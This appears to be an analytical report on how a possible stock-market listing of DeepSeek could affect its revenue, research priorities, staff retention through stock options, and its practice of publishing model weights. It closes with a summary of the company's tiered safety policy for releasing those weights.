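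The strongest reason to doubt Liang's fallback is his own forecast for the industry. In the same transcript, he said that AI developers could not expect very high profits, because only time and cost separated them from one another. He expected three or four Chinese companies to remain in serious competition, and thought prices were already low enough for a price war. If technical progress stopped, DeepSeek's rivals would catch up, and the companies would compete only on cost, with very similar models. DeepSeek would then have to rely on API sales just as they were likely to become less profitable.

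DeepSeek would still have an advantage if it remained the cheapest. Liang thinks companies that control their costs will earn a little more than the others, though that would fall short of 82.9%. MiniMax's founder said in August that its next model should cost about a third as much to run as the current one did at launch, and that MiniMax would use the saving to cut prices.

So far, DeepSeek has raised its prices steeply and reportedly kept its customers, which is unusual in a price war. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers can't get enough chips to meet demand. The shortage limits both how much DeepSeek can sell and how far anyone can undercut it. If chips became plentiful, DeepSeek could sell more, probably at lower prices. MiniMax was about to start using a large cluster of Chinese chips, so the shortage could start to ease soon.

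### What quarterly results could do to research

In Shanghai, DeepSeek would have to publish results every quarter, while Z.ai and MiniMax only have to report every six months in Hong Kong. DeepSeek's results would show revenue and profit, but not whether its research was going well. Liang's main research goal is continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after its training. He said in May that nobody had yet found a method that worked. A team can make progress on such a problem for two years without having anything to sell.

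The simplest way for DeepSeek to improve a quarter's results would be to move computing power from training to paying customers. Moving a tenth of its total capacity would give it about a third more to sell. At September's rate, that could bring in another 560 million yuan a quarter, equal to a month's revenue, if customers wanted it. DeepSeek would then have a weaker model or release it later, which outsiders would notice only long afterwards.

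This would mainly affect the largest training runs. Liang said exploratory research needs few chips, and described it as many people thinking about a problem for part of their time. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek tries to limit required work to half of its employees' hours and lets them choose what to do with the rest. Pressure for results could reduce that freedom, for example if managers moved researchers onto products, and the change would not appear in the accounts.

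A falling share price would add to the pressure even if sales were growing, because it makes raising money more expensive. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times what it had been a year earlier, yet by the end of August its shares had fallen about 60% from their June peak. TMTPost attributed the large falls in Z.ai's and MiniMax's shares to the end of restrictions on selling by pre-IPO investors.

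The listed rivals have not cut research so far. MiniMax's research spending rose by 139% in the first half of the year, to $297 million, and Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan, more than twice its revenue. Their shares were well up for much of that period, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave after a long decline. But it does show that investors in Chinese AI companies can tolerate large losses when they expect better models. Such investors might be less upset by a poor quarter at DeepSeek than by a disappointing model, in which case they would push Liang to release models early and often rather than to stop research.

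He could ignore them, because he would still control about 90% of the votes. He told the second-round investors that raising revenue was not a priority, and they still invested 105.5 billion yuan. He would also have little need to please the market for some time. If DeepSeek kept spending on infrastructure at its January-to-July rate, the 156.5 billion yuan it has raised would last about eight years, though it will probably spend faster.

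Liang's control protects the research only if he stays indifferent to the share price. A fall like Z.ai's would cut the value of his stake by about 245 billion yuan. He has shown little interest in that kind of wealth, but many of his employees may need the shares to be worth something.

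## Would tradable shares keep DeepSeek's researchers?

Tradable shares would probably help DeepSeek keep its researchers for a few years, but less than its two private funding rounds already have. Those rounds put a credible price on the staff's stock options. A listing would add a daily price and a way to sell, although Chinese rules would probably stop most employees from selling until about 2030.

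### Who left

Four DeepSeek researchers known outside the company took jobs elsewhere between November 2025 and April 2026. The dates and new jobs below come from Feng's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026).

| Researcher | Known at DeepSeek for | New job | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | V2 | Head of Xiaomi's MiMo model lab | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek's first language model | Tencent's Hunyuan model team | End of 2025 |
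| Ruan Chong | Models that handle images as well as text | Chief scientist at DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company | January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | R1 | One of the heads of agent work at ByteDance's Seed lab | April 2026 |

JRJ reported that Xiaomi poached Luo with pay of about 10 million yuan a year. But Luo had left DeepSeek long before joining Xiaomi. DeepSeek's technical reports credit everyone who worked on a model and put an asterisk beside the names of those who have since left the team. Luo's name already has one in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which came out 11 months before the move to Xiaomi. At least seven other names there have one too, so DeepSeek was losing people before R1 made its researchers famous.

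The later lists show departures during the fundraising. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), released in April, marked ten of about 270 researchers and engineers as departed, including Wang, Ruan and Guo. At least five of the ten were still on the team in December 2025, according to the list in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025). In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had asterisks beside nine of about 465 names. Seven of the nine were listed as current staff in V4, and three had been at DeepSeek since at least V3.

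Feng wrote that news of departures had almost stopped since the first round. Judging by the lists, people kept leaving at roughly the same pace, with at least five departures between December and April and at least seven between April and September. These counts are minimums because the lists omit anyone who left before working on the model in question. But the team was growing quickly, so the share of it leaving probably fell, and none of the recent leavers seems to have been as well known as Guo. Some of the seven may also have left before the round closed in June.

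Even so, DeepSeek has lost few people. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* counted 391 authors across 27 DeepSeek papers and found that 25 of them (6.4%) had left by June 2026. Only two of the 15 who appeared most often on the early model papers had gone. The count of 25 is plausible, because asterisks in the V3, V3.2 and V4 author lists mark at least 21 different people as having left. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reported that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed lab in a single year, about 30 of them for Tencent. Seed is much larger than DeepSeek, so its rate of loss may not have been higher.

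### How many people DeepSeek has to keep

*冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (Huang, 2026) gives DeepSeek's headcount as about 300 in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the V4.1-Flash list, which has 465 researchers and engineers and about 125 business and compliance staff. The list may include interns and people employed by other companies connected to Liang Wenfeng, or the figure of 300 may be out of date.

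The company is growing. In May it hired Cui Tianyi, a former engineer at the trading firm Jane Street, for its "harness" team, which builds the software that turns a model into an agent, according to Chow's *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (2026). Days after the first round closed, DeepSeek announced that it would at least double every department and advertised 33 kinds of job, including data-centre construction, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026). In September Cui advertised about 150 more openings and called the demand for staff unprecedented, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). Filling those openings would increase a staff of 300 by half, or the nearly 600 people on the list by about a quarter.

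### What the options were worth before 2026

An employee who has an option to buy *N* shares at a fixed price *K*, and uses it when each share is worth a higher price *P*, gains *N* × (*P* − *K*). Valuing the option before then is harder, because the standard method, the Black–Scholes formula, requires today's share price and a measure of how much it fluctuates. DeepSeek's researchers had neither, because no outsider had ever bought the shares.

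Employees usually value options below their cost to the company, even when the shares have a known price. Hall and Murphy showed in *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (2002) that this is because an employee who can't sell has a salary and much of their wealth tied to one company, whereas outside investors can spread their money across many. JRJ wrote that DeepSeek's options had become almost worthless while Z.ai's shares were rising sharply.

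DeepSeek held talks with investors in April mainly to reassure its researchers and had no urgent need for capital, according to two people quoted in the Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff*. Its cash pay was competitive, but options typically make up a large part of an AI researcher's pay, and its rivals could point to a valuation. Moonshot was valued at $18 billion at the time, MiniMax at $34 billion and Z.ai at $58 billion. Investors cited by Zhang (2026), in *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation*, also saw the round as a way to set a market price for DeepSeek's options.

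The Financial Times reported that if Liang and the investors could not agree on terms, DeepSeek could instead buy back some shares or value itself by a formula based on its performance. A buyback would have given researchers cash, but at a price set by the company, and Liang would have chosen the formula. Researchers would have had more reason to trust the price paid by an outside investor, which loses money if it pays too much.

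### What rivals offered

The largest reported offer went to Guo. Tech Buzz China put it at close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, but JRJ described the same sum as Guo's total package. JRJ's account is more believable because ChinaTechNews put the highest yearly pay for elite AI specialists at 20 million yuan, and 100 million spread over four or five years would be about that much.

Rivals can offer researchers leading roles as well as pay. A headhunter told Xu (2026), in *AI人才3次大迁徙*, that most of the core researchers still at DeepSeek and Moonshot hold large option grants and would gain little from a similar job elsewhere. The exception was someone who could take charge of a whole area, as Luo did at Xiaomi. Three of the four researchers in the table above took leading roles. Higher option values do little to counter such offers, because a small lab has few leading roles of its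 own.

Liang told the first-round investors in May that team stability mattered "more than money or resources" and that losing it was DeepSeek's biggest risk, according to Tech Buzz China. In the leaked transcript, he reportedly called stability the company's only core interest and said the options that came with the first round had greatly reduced the risk. He had reason to sound confident, because he was asking those investors for money. The headhunter's account supports him, although the September author list shows that some researchers still left.

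### An option worked through

DeepSeek has not published its option plan, but suppose that a researcher received an option on 0.01% of the company in April 2026, after Liang had increased its capital, at the $10 billion valuation then under discussion. Buying the shares would cost $1 million. The option would vest over four years, a quarter each year.

The researcher's option covers a fixed number of shares, so the stake it represents shrank when DeepSeek issued new shares to investors. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan to about 19.9 million, which reduced the stake from 0.01% to about 0.0075%. At November's valuation of about $90 billion, that is worth about $6.8 million, for a gain of $5.8 million after paying the exercise price. (At the widely reported valuation of $91.7 billion, the gain would be $5.9 million.) An IPO that sold another 10% of the company would reduce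 the percentage again, but not the value of the option, as long as the new shareholders paid a fair price.

Vesting makes leaving expensive. If the researcher left in April 2027, they would keep a quarter of the option, a gain of about $1.4 million, and lose $4.3 million, or 29 million yuan. A rival paying the top rate of 20 million yuan a year could make up for that loss in about a year and a half, not counting the lost DeepSeek salary. The options therefore protect DeepSeek against ordinary offers but not the highest ones.

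Someone who joined in November would gain less. The table compares the researcher's gain with that of a recruit whose option covers the same number of shares but has an exercise price based on a $90 billion valuation. It assumes that both options have fully vested and that DeepSeek issues no more shares.

| DeepSeek's later value | Gain on the April option | Gain on the November option |
|---|---|---|
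| $36 billion (a 60% fall) | $1.7 million | nothing |
| $90 billion | $5.8 million | nothing |
| $180 billion | $12.6 million | $6.8 million |

DeepSeek's value would have to rise to about $167 billion for the recruit to gain $5.8 million. The company has recruited so heavily since June that much of its staff may soon be in this position.

DeepSeek can reduce the problem by setting a lower exercise price. Under the Chinese regulator's Opinion No. 17 (2023), a company applying to list should in principle not set the price below its latest audited net assets per share or an appraised value. If DeepSeek still had most of the 156.5 billion yuan it has raised, its net assets would be roughly a quarter of its valuation, so it could perhaps give new staff options to buy shares at about a quarter of the price investors paid. It would have to record the discount as an expense, which would increase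 its losses just before it applied to list.

DeepSeek has enough equity to make large grants to its staff. One per cent of the company is worth about 6 billion yuan, or 20 million yuan for each of 300 employees. Opinion No. 17 allows outstanding options to cover up to 15 per cent of the shares before the IPO. Feng found no partnership on the company register that clearly holds shares for staff, but options don't appear there until someone exercises them. Senior employees have reportedly received sizeable grants.

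### When staff could sell

Under Opinion No. 17, employees who still had options when DeepSeek applied to list could not exercise them while the authorities reviewed the application. If they exercised them after the listing, they would have to promise to keep the shares for three years from the purchase, and then to follow the limits on directors' sales. A director can normally sell at most 25% of their shares each year.

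Buying the shares shortly before DeepSeek applies would save them only a few months, because the three-year rule covers shares acquired in the year before an application. In the example, the researcher could buy the first quarter of the shares in April 2027 for $250,000. If DeepSeek then applied and listed in September 2027, the researcher could not sell until April 2030. If they held the shares through a partnership that Liang controlled, they would probably have to wait until September 2030, as he would.

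STAR Market rules are stricter for the people a company names as its core technical staff. After the initial lock-up, they can sell at most a quarter of their pre-IPO shares a year for four years, though they can carry over any unused allowance. If DeepSeek is losing money when it lists, they can't sell until it makes a profit or three full financial years have passed. They also can't sell within six months of leaving.

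A lock-up only stops people from selling, so a researcher whose options have vested can buy the shares, move to ByteDance and wait for the lock-up to end. Many Chinese companies discourage this by requiring staff who leave before then to give up their shares at a low price. If DeepSeek's plan has such a clause, a listing in 2027 could keep its early staff until 2030. If not, the vesting schedule will affect how long they stay much more than the exchange's rules will.

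DeepSeek could give its staff cash without listing by buying back their shares, as ByteDance, another private company, regularly does. Buying back 1% of DeepSeek at the second-round price would cost less than 4% of the money it has raised, and staff could have the cash before the company applied to list. Liang reportedly hopes to pay for incentives with IPO proceeds, but a buyback would be a more direct use of the company's money. A listing, however, would let employees sell whether or not the company was willing to buy.

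### Do people stay after an IPO?

Research on American companies suggests that options mostly delay departures. In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep studied companies that gave large option grants to employees at all levels. Fewer people left in the next two years, but departures rose in the third year by about as much as they had fallen, apparently because employees had waited for their options to vest. If DeepSeek's staff behaved the same way, and most received their grants in 2026, departures would rise towards the end of the decade.

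An IPO also creates a risk that employees will leave, because it makes some of them rich enough to start companies. Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie used American census records in *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017) to compare companies that completed an IPO with others that tried and withdrew. More employees left for start-ups after a successful IPO, while moves to established companies did not change. Bernstein's comparison of similar companies found that after an IPO, patents were cited less and skilled inventors were more likely to leave, but the listed companies also attracted new inventors.

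These studies cover many industries, and most of the companies had far lower valuations than DeepSeek and founders with far less control. Still, they suggest a risk that staff will leave to start their own companies, which DeepSeek has largely avoided so far. Feng found almost no founders among its former staff, at a time when people leaving other Chinese AI teams could quickly raise money at valuations of several billion yuan. Feng attributes this to most leavers going to other labs or universities, and to DeepSeek's simple hierarchy, which produced few of the managers whom venture capitalists like to back. Both conditions could change as the company grows and its staff become wealthy.

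Liang asked the first-round investors not to poach his staff or fund any competitors his staff started. That gives DeepSeek some protection, since many of the likely backers of such companies are now its shareholders. But Tech Buzz China reports that Sequoia, Hillhouse and Alibaba stayed out of the first round, so they had no reason to promise anything. A researcher who had sold a few million dollars' worth of shares might not need any of these investors to start a company.

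### What Z.ai and MiniMax can show so far

Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed for less than a year, and there seems to be no public count of how many researchers have left either company since January. Their share prices do show how unequally a listing can reward employees who do similar work. At the end of August, Z.ai's shares had fallen a long way from their June peak but were still worth about ten times their issue price, so an option granted at the issue price was very valuable. An option granted at the peak would not have been worth exercising until the shares rose by 150%. MiniMax's market value had fallen by about 65% from its March peak when Tech Buzz China wrote about it in June.

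A falling share price can lead staff to leave. An in-house recruiter of senior staff at a large technology company told Xu that shares make up more than half of core technical staff's pay at such companies, so a flat or falling price makes it harder to keep them. The recruiter's main example was Kuaishou, a listed video company that lost the core of its text-model team while its shares were under pressure, and Meituan had a similar problem. This is one person's explanation, and Kuaishou's researchers may have had other reasons to leave. DeepSeek does not yet face this risk, because a private company's last funding price can stay in place for months, while staff at a listed company can see their shares lose value from day to day.

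Companies on the STAR Market can grant employees shares at less than half the market price if an independent financial adviser explains why the price is reasonable. All their share plans together can cover up to 20% of the company. If DeepSeek listed there, it could therefore offer new recruits valuable shares even after its share price had fallen, but this would dilute other shareholders.

### Other reasons to stay

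DeepSeek's working conditions are unusual in Chinese technology. Feng reported that its researchers rarely work overtime, don't clock in and have no formal performance targets. Liang thinks tired people make poor decisions that waste computing power. The people who spoke to the Financial Times said most staff believed in his approach, and that a lab organised this way was hard to find elsewhere.

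In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports, which kept them from travelling abroad freely. DeepSeek has not publicly explained the arrangement, and it is unclear whether it continues. Holding passports would make it harder for researchers to move to an American lab, but all four researchers in the table above went to companies in China.

Chinese law lets a company bar senior technical staff from working for a competitor for up to two years if it compensates them. Guo was still on the V3.2 team list in December 2025 and joined ByteDance in April 2026, so DeepSeek does not seem to have enforced such a ban against Guo.

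Rapid growth could weaken the working conditions that have kept people at DeepSeek. Its research staff had essentially two levels, Liang and everyone else, and that will be hard to preserve with several hundred researchers. In October DeepSeek merged the harness team with its web, app and platform teams into a product department and began urgently recruiting product managers, according to Feng. Researchers who joined a small lab to choose their own problems may leave if it becomes an ordinary technology company. A high share price would make leaving easier for those whose options have vested.

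## Would a listed DeepSeek go on publishing its weights?

A listed DeepSeek would probably go on publishing model weights, but it might withhold those of its strongest models. Liang Wenfeng wants to publish and has the votes to insist on it, and the two Chinese AI developers that listed in January 2026 have both continued to publish weights. However, DeepSeek has no obligation to publish, and a safety policy it issued on 3 December already gives it grounds for withholding weights.

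### What DeepSeek publishes

DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* in September 2026 and updated it in October. Anyone can download its weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's terms have so far become looser. The original V3, released a month before R1, came with the company's own licence, which banned military use and several other applications. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek has used the MIT licence for every model since R1.

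DeepSeek also publishes technical reports on how it designs and trains its models, and it releases some of its software. In February 2025, for example, it released several tools it uses to run large numbers of chips efficiently, including its file system.

DeepSeek does not release its training data or the complete code for training a model. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, the company describes itself as "adhering to an open-source approach", but Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, found that the document describes the data only in general terms, as public material from the internet and licensed material from other companies. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

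Strictly speaking, publishing a model's weights does not make it open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to publish the full code and parameters, and to say where the training data came from and how it was processed, according to an April 2025 paper on the Chinese commerce ministry's website. People who download V4.1-Flash can run and adapt it, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

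### What Liang told investors

If the leaked transcript is genuine, Liang discussed the subject at length at the May 2026 investor meeting. In the full Chinese text, he says DeepSeek will publish its models and that its strongest model will "probably" be open too, because he cannot see what DeepSeek would gain by closing it. Reuters, relaying a Chinese report of the meeting, wrote "likely".

He was firmer when asked whether the published model was the same as the one DeepSeek ran for its customers. He said it was, and that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model while using a better one in its own service.

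That promise covers the models DeepSeek sells, but not those it keeps for internal use. Liang also said that DeepSeek's models should first be useful to its own staff, who need them to develop the next version. If DeepSeek built a model too expensive to offer to the public, it could use the model privately for research without breaking the promise.

Some English versions of the transcript seem to contradict this, but they contain a "not" that is absent from the full Chinese text. One has Liang speak of a decision "not to open source right now". Another, in Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, has him describe "not open-sourcing" as an example of restraint. In the Chinese text, Liang explains why DeepSeek charges less than it could, then says "开源这个事，其实也是一样的", or "open-sourcing is actually the same". He then calls it a concession that pleases employees,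 the public and other companies, which would be a strange way to describe keeping a model closed. Wu, who worked from a version edited by Tencent's news service, also suspected a transcription error. The added "not" is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek planned to stop publishing.

### Why Liang thinks publishing pays

Liang's commercial argument depends on DeepSeek's costs. He said DeepSeek set its API prices so that a new server would pay for itself in about ten months, and called this a six-fold profit. That figure is correct if the server lasts 60 months, or five years, the period over which he would write off Nvidia's chips. He would write off Huawei's chips over three years at most, so the same price would bring in at most 3.6 times the server's cost.

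Liang was confident that independent hosts could not run the models cheaply enough to undercut DeepSeek. He said small companies lacked the engineers to make the model run efficiently, while large ones found it hard to organise their staff to cut costs. He thought Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times DeepSeek's.

Even so, a host with much higher costs than DeepSeek could make money at DeepSeek's prices, especially since the August increase. Liang said the argument would fail if DeepSeek wanted a hundred-fold profit, because a company with 20 times its costs could then undercut it.

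Liang also pointed to 2025, when people had expected Tencent to take DeepSeek's app users by putting the published model in its own products, and said he had seen no such conflict all year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because DeepSeek earned nothing from those users and would have saved money if they had left. Losing business customers would reduce its revenue.

Liang also sees publishing as a way to hold his team together. He said that DeepSeek's shared vision required openness, and that he couldn't organise people without that vision. When he cut the price of one model to a quarter, employees cheered in the company's group chat. If they feel the same way about open weights, withholding the weights would endanger the stability of the team, which Liang considers DeepSeek's only core interest. Even a shareholder who cared only about profit would have reason to worry about that.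 The argument may weaken as DeepSeek hires hundreds of people who didn't join when it was a small research lab.

Outsiders who run the model also save DeepSeek computing power. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it did not have enough chips to serve them, but it still planned to release the weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that other companies' computing power can then help a model spread. DeepSeek is short of chips too, so it could not have served some of the users it loses to other hosts. Others are foreign companies that would never send confidential data to a server in China.

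Liang's broadest argument was that no company could keep the profits of AI for itself. He said a company that wanted 5% of the world's output would lose to one that was content with 1%, which would lose in turn to one that wanted 0.1%. This would continue until the share was too small to sustain a company. Public shareholders might accept this as a prediction about competition, but people who buy shares at 90 times sales usually hope for larger profits than it implies.

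### The December safety policy

DeepSeek's new policy commits it to open weights in general but makes it harder to publish the weights of its most capable models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest English account of the 12-page summary. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish the weights. It could therefore sell a model that nobody can download, though Liang reportedly told investors it would not.

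The company will assess each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. For each danger, it will compare the model with the strongest one that anyone can already download and with the leading closed models.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
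| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

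DeepSeek will classify a model separately in each area instead of using its average score, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with ordinary overall results could face the strictest test if it is unusually good at hacking. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, as ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

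The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so they will move. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that would have been in L2 may drop into L1. This is reasonable because publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download one that is just as capable. But it also means each company's release makes the next one easier, even if the earlier release was a mistake.

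DeepSeek's own progress would push its models the other way, towards L3. In May, Liang thought Chinese developers might match foreign models within the year, at least for the kind of AI that existed then. If DeepSeek did catch up in any of the four areas, as it has been trying to do, its best model would fall into L3. The policy is therefore most likely to stop publication once DeepSeek has caught up.

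The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, legal affairs, research and product, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026). It can invite outside experts and will rely on judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the strongest models. Liu questions whether AI companies will obey rules they set themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

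A listed DeepSeek could make more money by keeping a very capable model to itself, and the policy would give it a respectable reason to do so. DeepSeek has said that its future model cards, the descriptions that accompany published models, will explain why it considered publication acceptable. This would help people judge the models it released. But if it withheld a model, people might never learn whether the committee was worried about biological weapons or about competitors such as Alibaba.

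### Does anything bind DeepSeek?

The MIT licence protects people who already have DeepSeek's models, but it does not oblige the company to publish future ones. Liang made his promise at a private meeting, and for the strongest model he said only "probably". DeepSeek describes the December policy as an internal framework, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), so the company can presumably change it.

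A listing could make a promise to publish weights more binding. China's securities law requires a company and its controlling shareholder to disclose their public commitments, and to compensate investors for losses caused by breaking them. When the company listed, DeepSeek or Liang could formally commit to publishing its weights.

The people who depend on open weights, however, are mostly developers and researchers, and this protection would give them no claim unless they also owned shares. Shareholders could claim only if they had lost money, and DeepSeek's share price might well rise if the company kept a valuable model to itself. DeepSeek could also write the commitment into its charter, but Liang would have enough votes to remove it.

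### The case for closing the weights

Public shareholders could fairly ask why DeepSeek should pay to train a model that its rivals can then sell. The question will become more pressing as models grow. Liang estimated that the largest American model uses about 800 billion parameters per token, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. He said that to train a model as large as the American one, DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek hoped to begin training a model that uses about 150 billion parameters per token at the end of 2026 or in 2027.

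A larger model is also harder for others to run, since it needs more linked chips and enough customers to keep them busy. Small hosts might drop out, but Alibaba and Tencent have large cloud businesses and far more chips than DeepSeek. Liang said the big internet companies might be getting well over 100,000 Huawei chips, more than six times DeepSeek's allotment. Efficiency would be less of an advantage to DeepSeek if it had no spare chips for new customers and a rival did.

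If Liang's work on continual learning led to a model that kept learning after its release, the version serving customers would gradually become better than the one DeepSeek had published. The model's most valuable knowledge might come from a particular company's work, and DeepSeek could not publish that without exposing the customer's secrets. DeepSeek could still release the starting version of each model, but people who downloaded it would no longer have the product that customers were paying for.

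Shareholders could not force Liang to close the weights, but he might change his mind. There is a precedent at Meta, a listed company whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the votes. In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued for publishing weights, noting that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models. In April 2026 Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, without weights. DeepSeek does depend on selling access, so Liang has a reason to close its models that Zuckerberg lacked in 2024.

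### What other Chinese developers have done

Z.ai and MiniMax are again the closest comparisons. Moonshot is still private, and Alibaba has been on the stock market since 2014.

| Model | Company's position | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-4.7, December 2025 | Weeks before its listing | Published under the MIT licence |
| Z.ai's GLM-5, February 2026 | Weeks after its listing | Published under the MIT licence |
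| MiniMax's M2, October 2025 | Months before its listing | Published under the MIT licence |
| MiniMax's M2.7, March 2026 | Two months after its listing | Published in April; commercial users need written permission |
| MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, October 2026 | Nine months after its listing | Published |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Preparing to list | Published 12 days after launch |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Long listed | Withheld |

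Z.ai's record is encouraging. It released its new flagship, GLM-5, about five weeks after its listing, on the same terms as before. In March, however, it offered one faster variant, GLM-5-Turbo, only as a paid service.

MiniMax became more restrictive. It first sold M2.7 as a service and published the weights some weeks later, under a licence that barred other companies from selling access without its permission. MiniMax staff said that some hosts had served poor versions of its earlier models under its name. That may be true. Liang told investors that he also worried about hosts setting up DeepSeek's model badly, though not about their taking its business, and his solution was to give them more help. MiniMax's restrictions also protected its income, as one would expect of a newly listed company.

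Two companies over less than a year provide limited evidence. Both companies' shares were also very expensive for part of that time, so their managers had little reason to seek extra revenue from their licences. MiniMax launched another flagship model, M4, on 4 December, according to TechNode. M4's licence terms should provide more evidence of how MiniMax behaves after a large fall in its share price.

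Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is a poor guide to how a listing would affect DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported the model's launch in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Alibaba had been listed for years when it began publishing large numbers of Qwen models, and it has kept its Max models closed since early 2025. It still published the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B in December. Alibaba can make money from open weights in a way that DeepSeek cannot, because free models can attract developers who then rent Alibaba's computers.

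Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and by early December it led the open-weight models in the ranking that Sebastian Raschka used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A company preparing to list has good reason to want that kind of attention. DeepSeek now has the same reason, so investors may not learn much from its behaviour before an IPO about what it will do afterwards.

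### Ways to publish less

The simplest compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing would be for DeepSeek to delay the release of each model's weights. Liang said he was comfortable releasing a new version every two or three months, so if DeepSeek published the weights three months after launch, they would usually be about one version old. Customers who wanted the latest model would have to pay DeepSeek, while researchers would still get nearly everything eventually. The company would also have time to discover dangerous behaviour before releasing the weights. Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, so a three-month delay could double the gap if other developers did the same.

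DeepSeek could also publish only its smaller models, as Alibaba does. It already sells each generation in different sizes, so it could release the weights for Flash and withhold those for Pro. Most people who run models on their own machines would lose little, because they cannot afford the hardware for the largest ones, but researchers who study the most advanced abilities would lose much more.

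A stricter licence could address the shareholders' main complaint with less harm to everyone else than withholding the weights. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 let anyone use the model but required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. DeepSeek could go further and charge large cloud companies for hosting its models, while leaving them free for researchers and small businesses. It would have a fair chance of enforcing this against Alibaba or Tencent, which are easy to find and sue in China, but could do little about a small host abroad.

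Removing dangerous abilities is harder. Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%. A model that is good at programming can work out much of what was left out, and people who have the weights can also train the missing knowledge back in.

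Of these compromises, a delay or a stricter licence seems most likely if a listed DeepSeek came under pressure to earn more. Either would bring in money without a public break with Liang's principles. If the pressure came from the safety policy instead, DeepSeek would be more likely to withhold its largest models, since a licence would not stop criminals.

### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese officials have encouraged open models without saying clearly whether companies should publish the strongest ones. In March 2025 Lou Qinjian, a spokesman for the national legislature, said that DeepSeek's success showed the value of an open and sharing approach (Cao, 2025, *Guardrails needed for AI growth*). That August, the government promised in its "AI Plus" plan to support open-source communities. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) concluded in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support had contributed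 substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models but might not continue.

In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed that developers should need government approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Open-source technology would get that approval automatically, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. They thought the reaction was overblown, and reported a view that the proposal was aimed at foreign takeovers of Chinese AI companies. As drafted, the proposal would not stop DeepSeek from publishing its weights, but it would let the government do so later by ending the automatic approval.

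The Shanghai Stock Exchange's interest in download rankings gives DeepSeek a reason to keep publishing its weights for now, but that reason would largely disappear after the listing. The Chinese government might still value the influence that Chinese models bring abroad, though other governments are trying to limit it. In October the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. If foreign use fell, or if DeepSeek's models became useful enough to foreign armed forces, officials in Beijing might see less point in giving them away.

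### Why it matters for safety

DeepSeek cannot recall a model once other people have copied the weights. On its own service, it can block requests, look for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. People who run the model themselves can leave out those protections.

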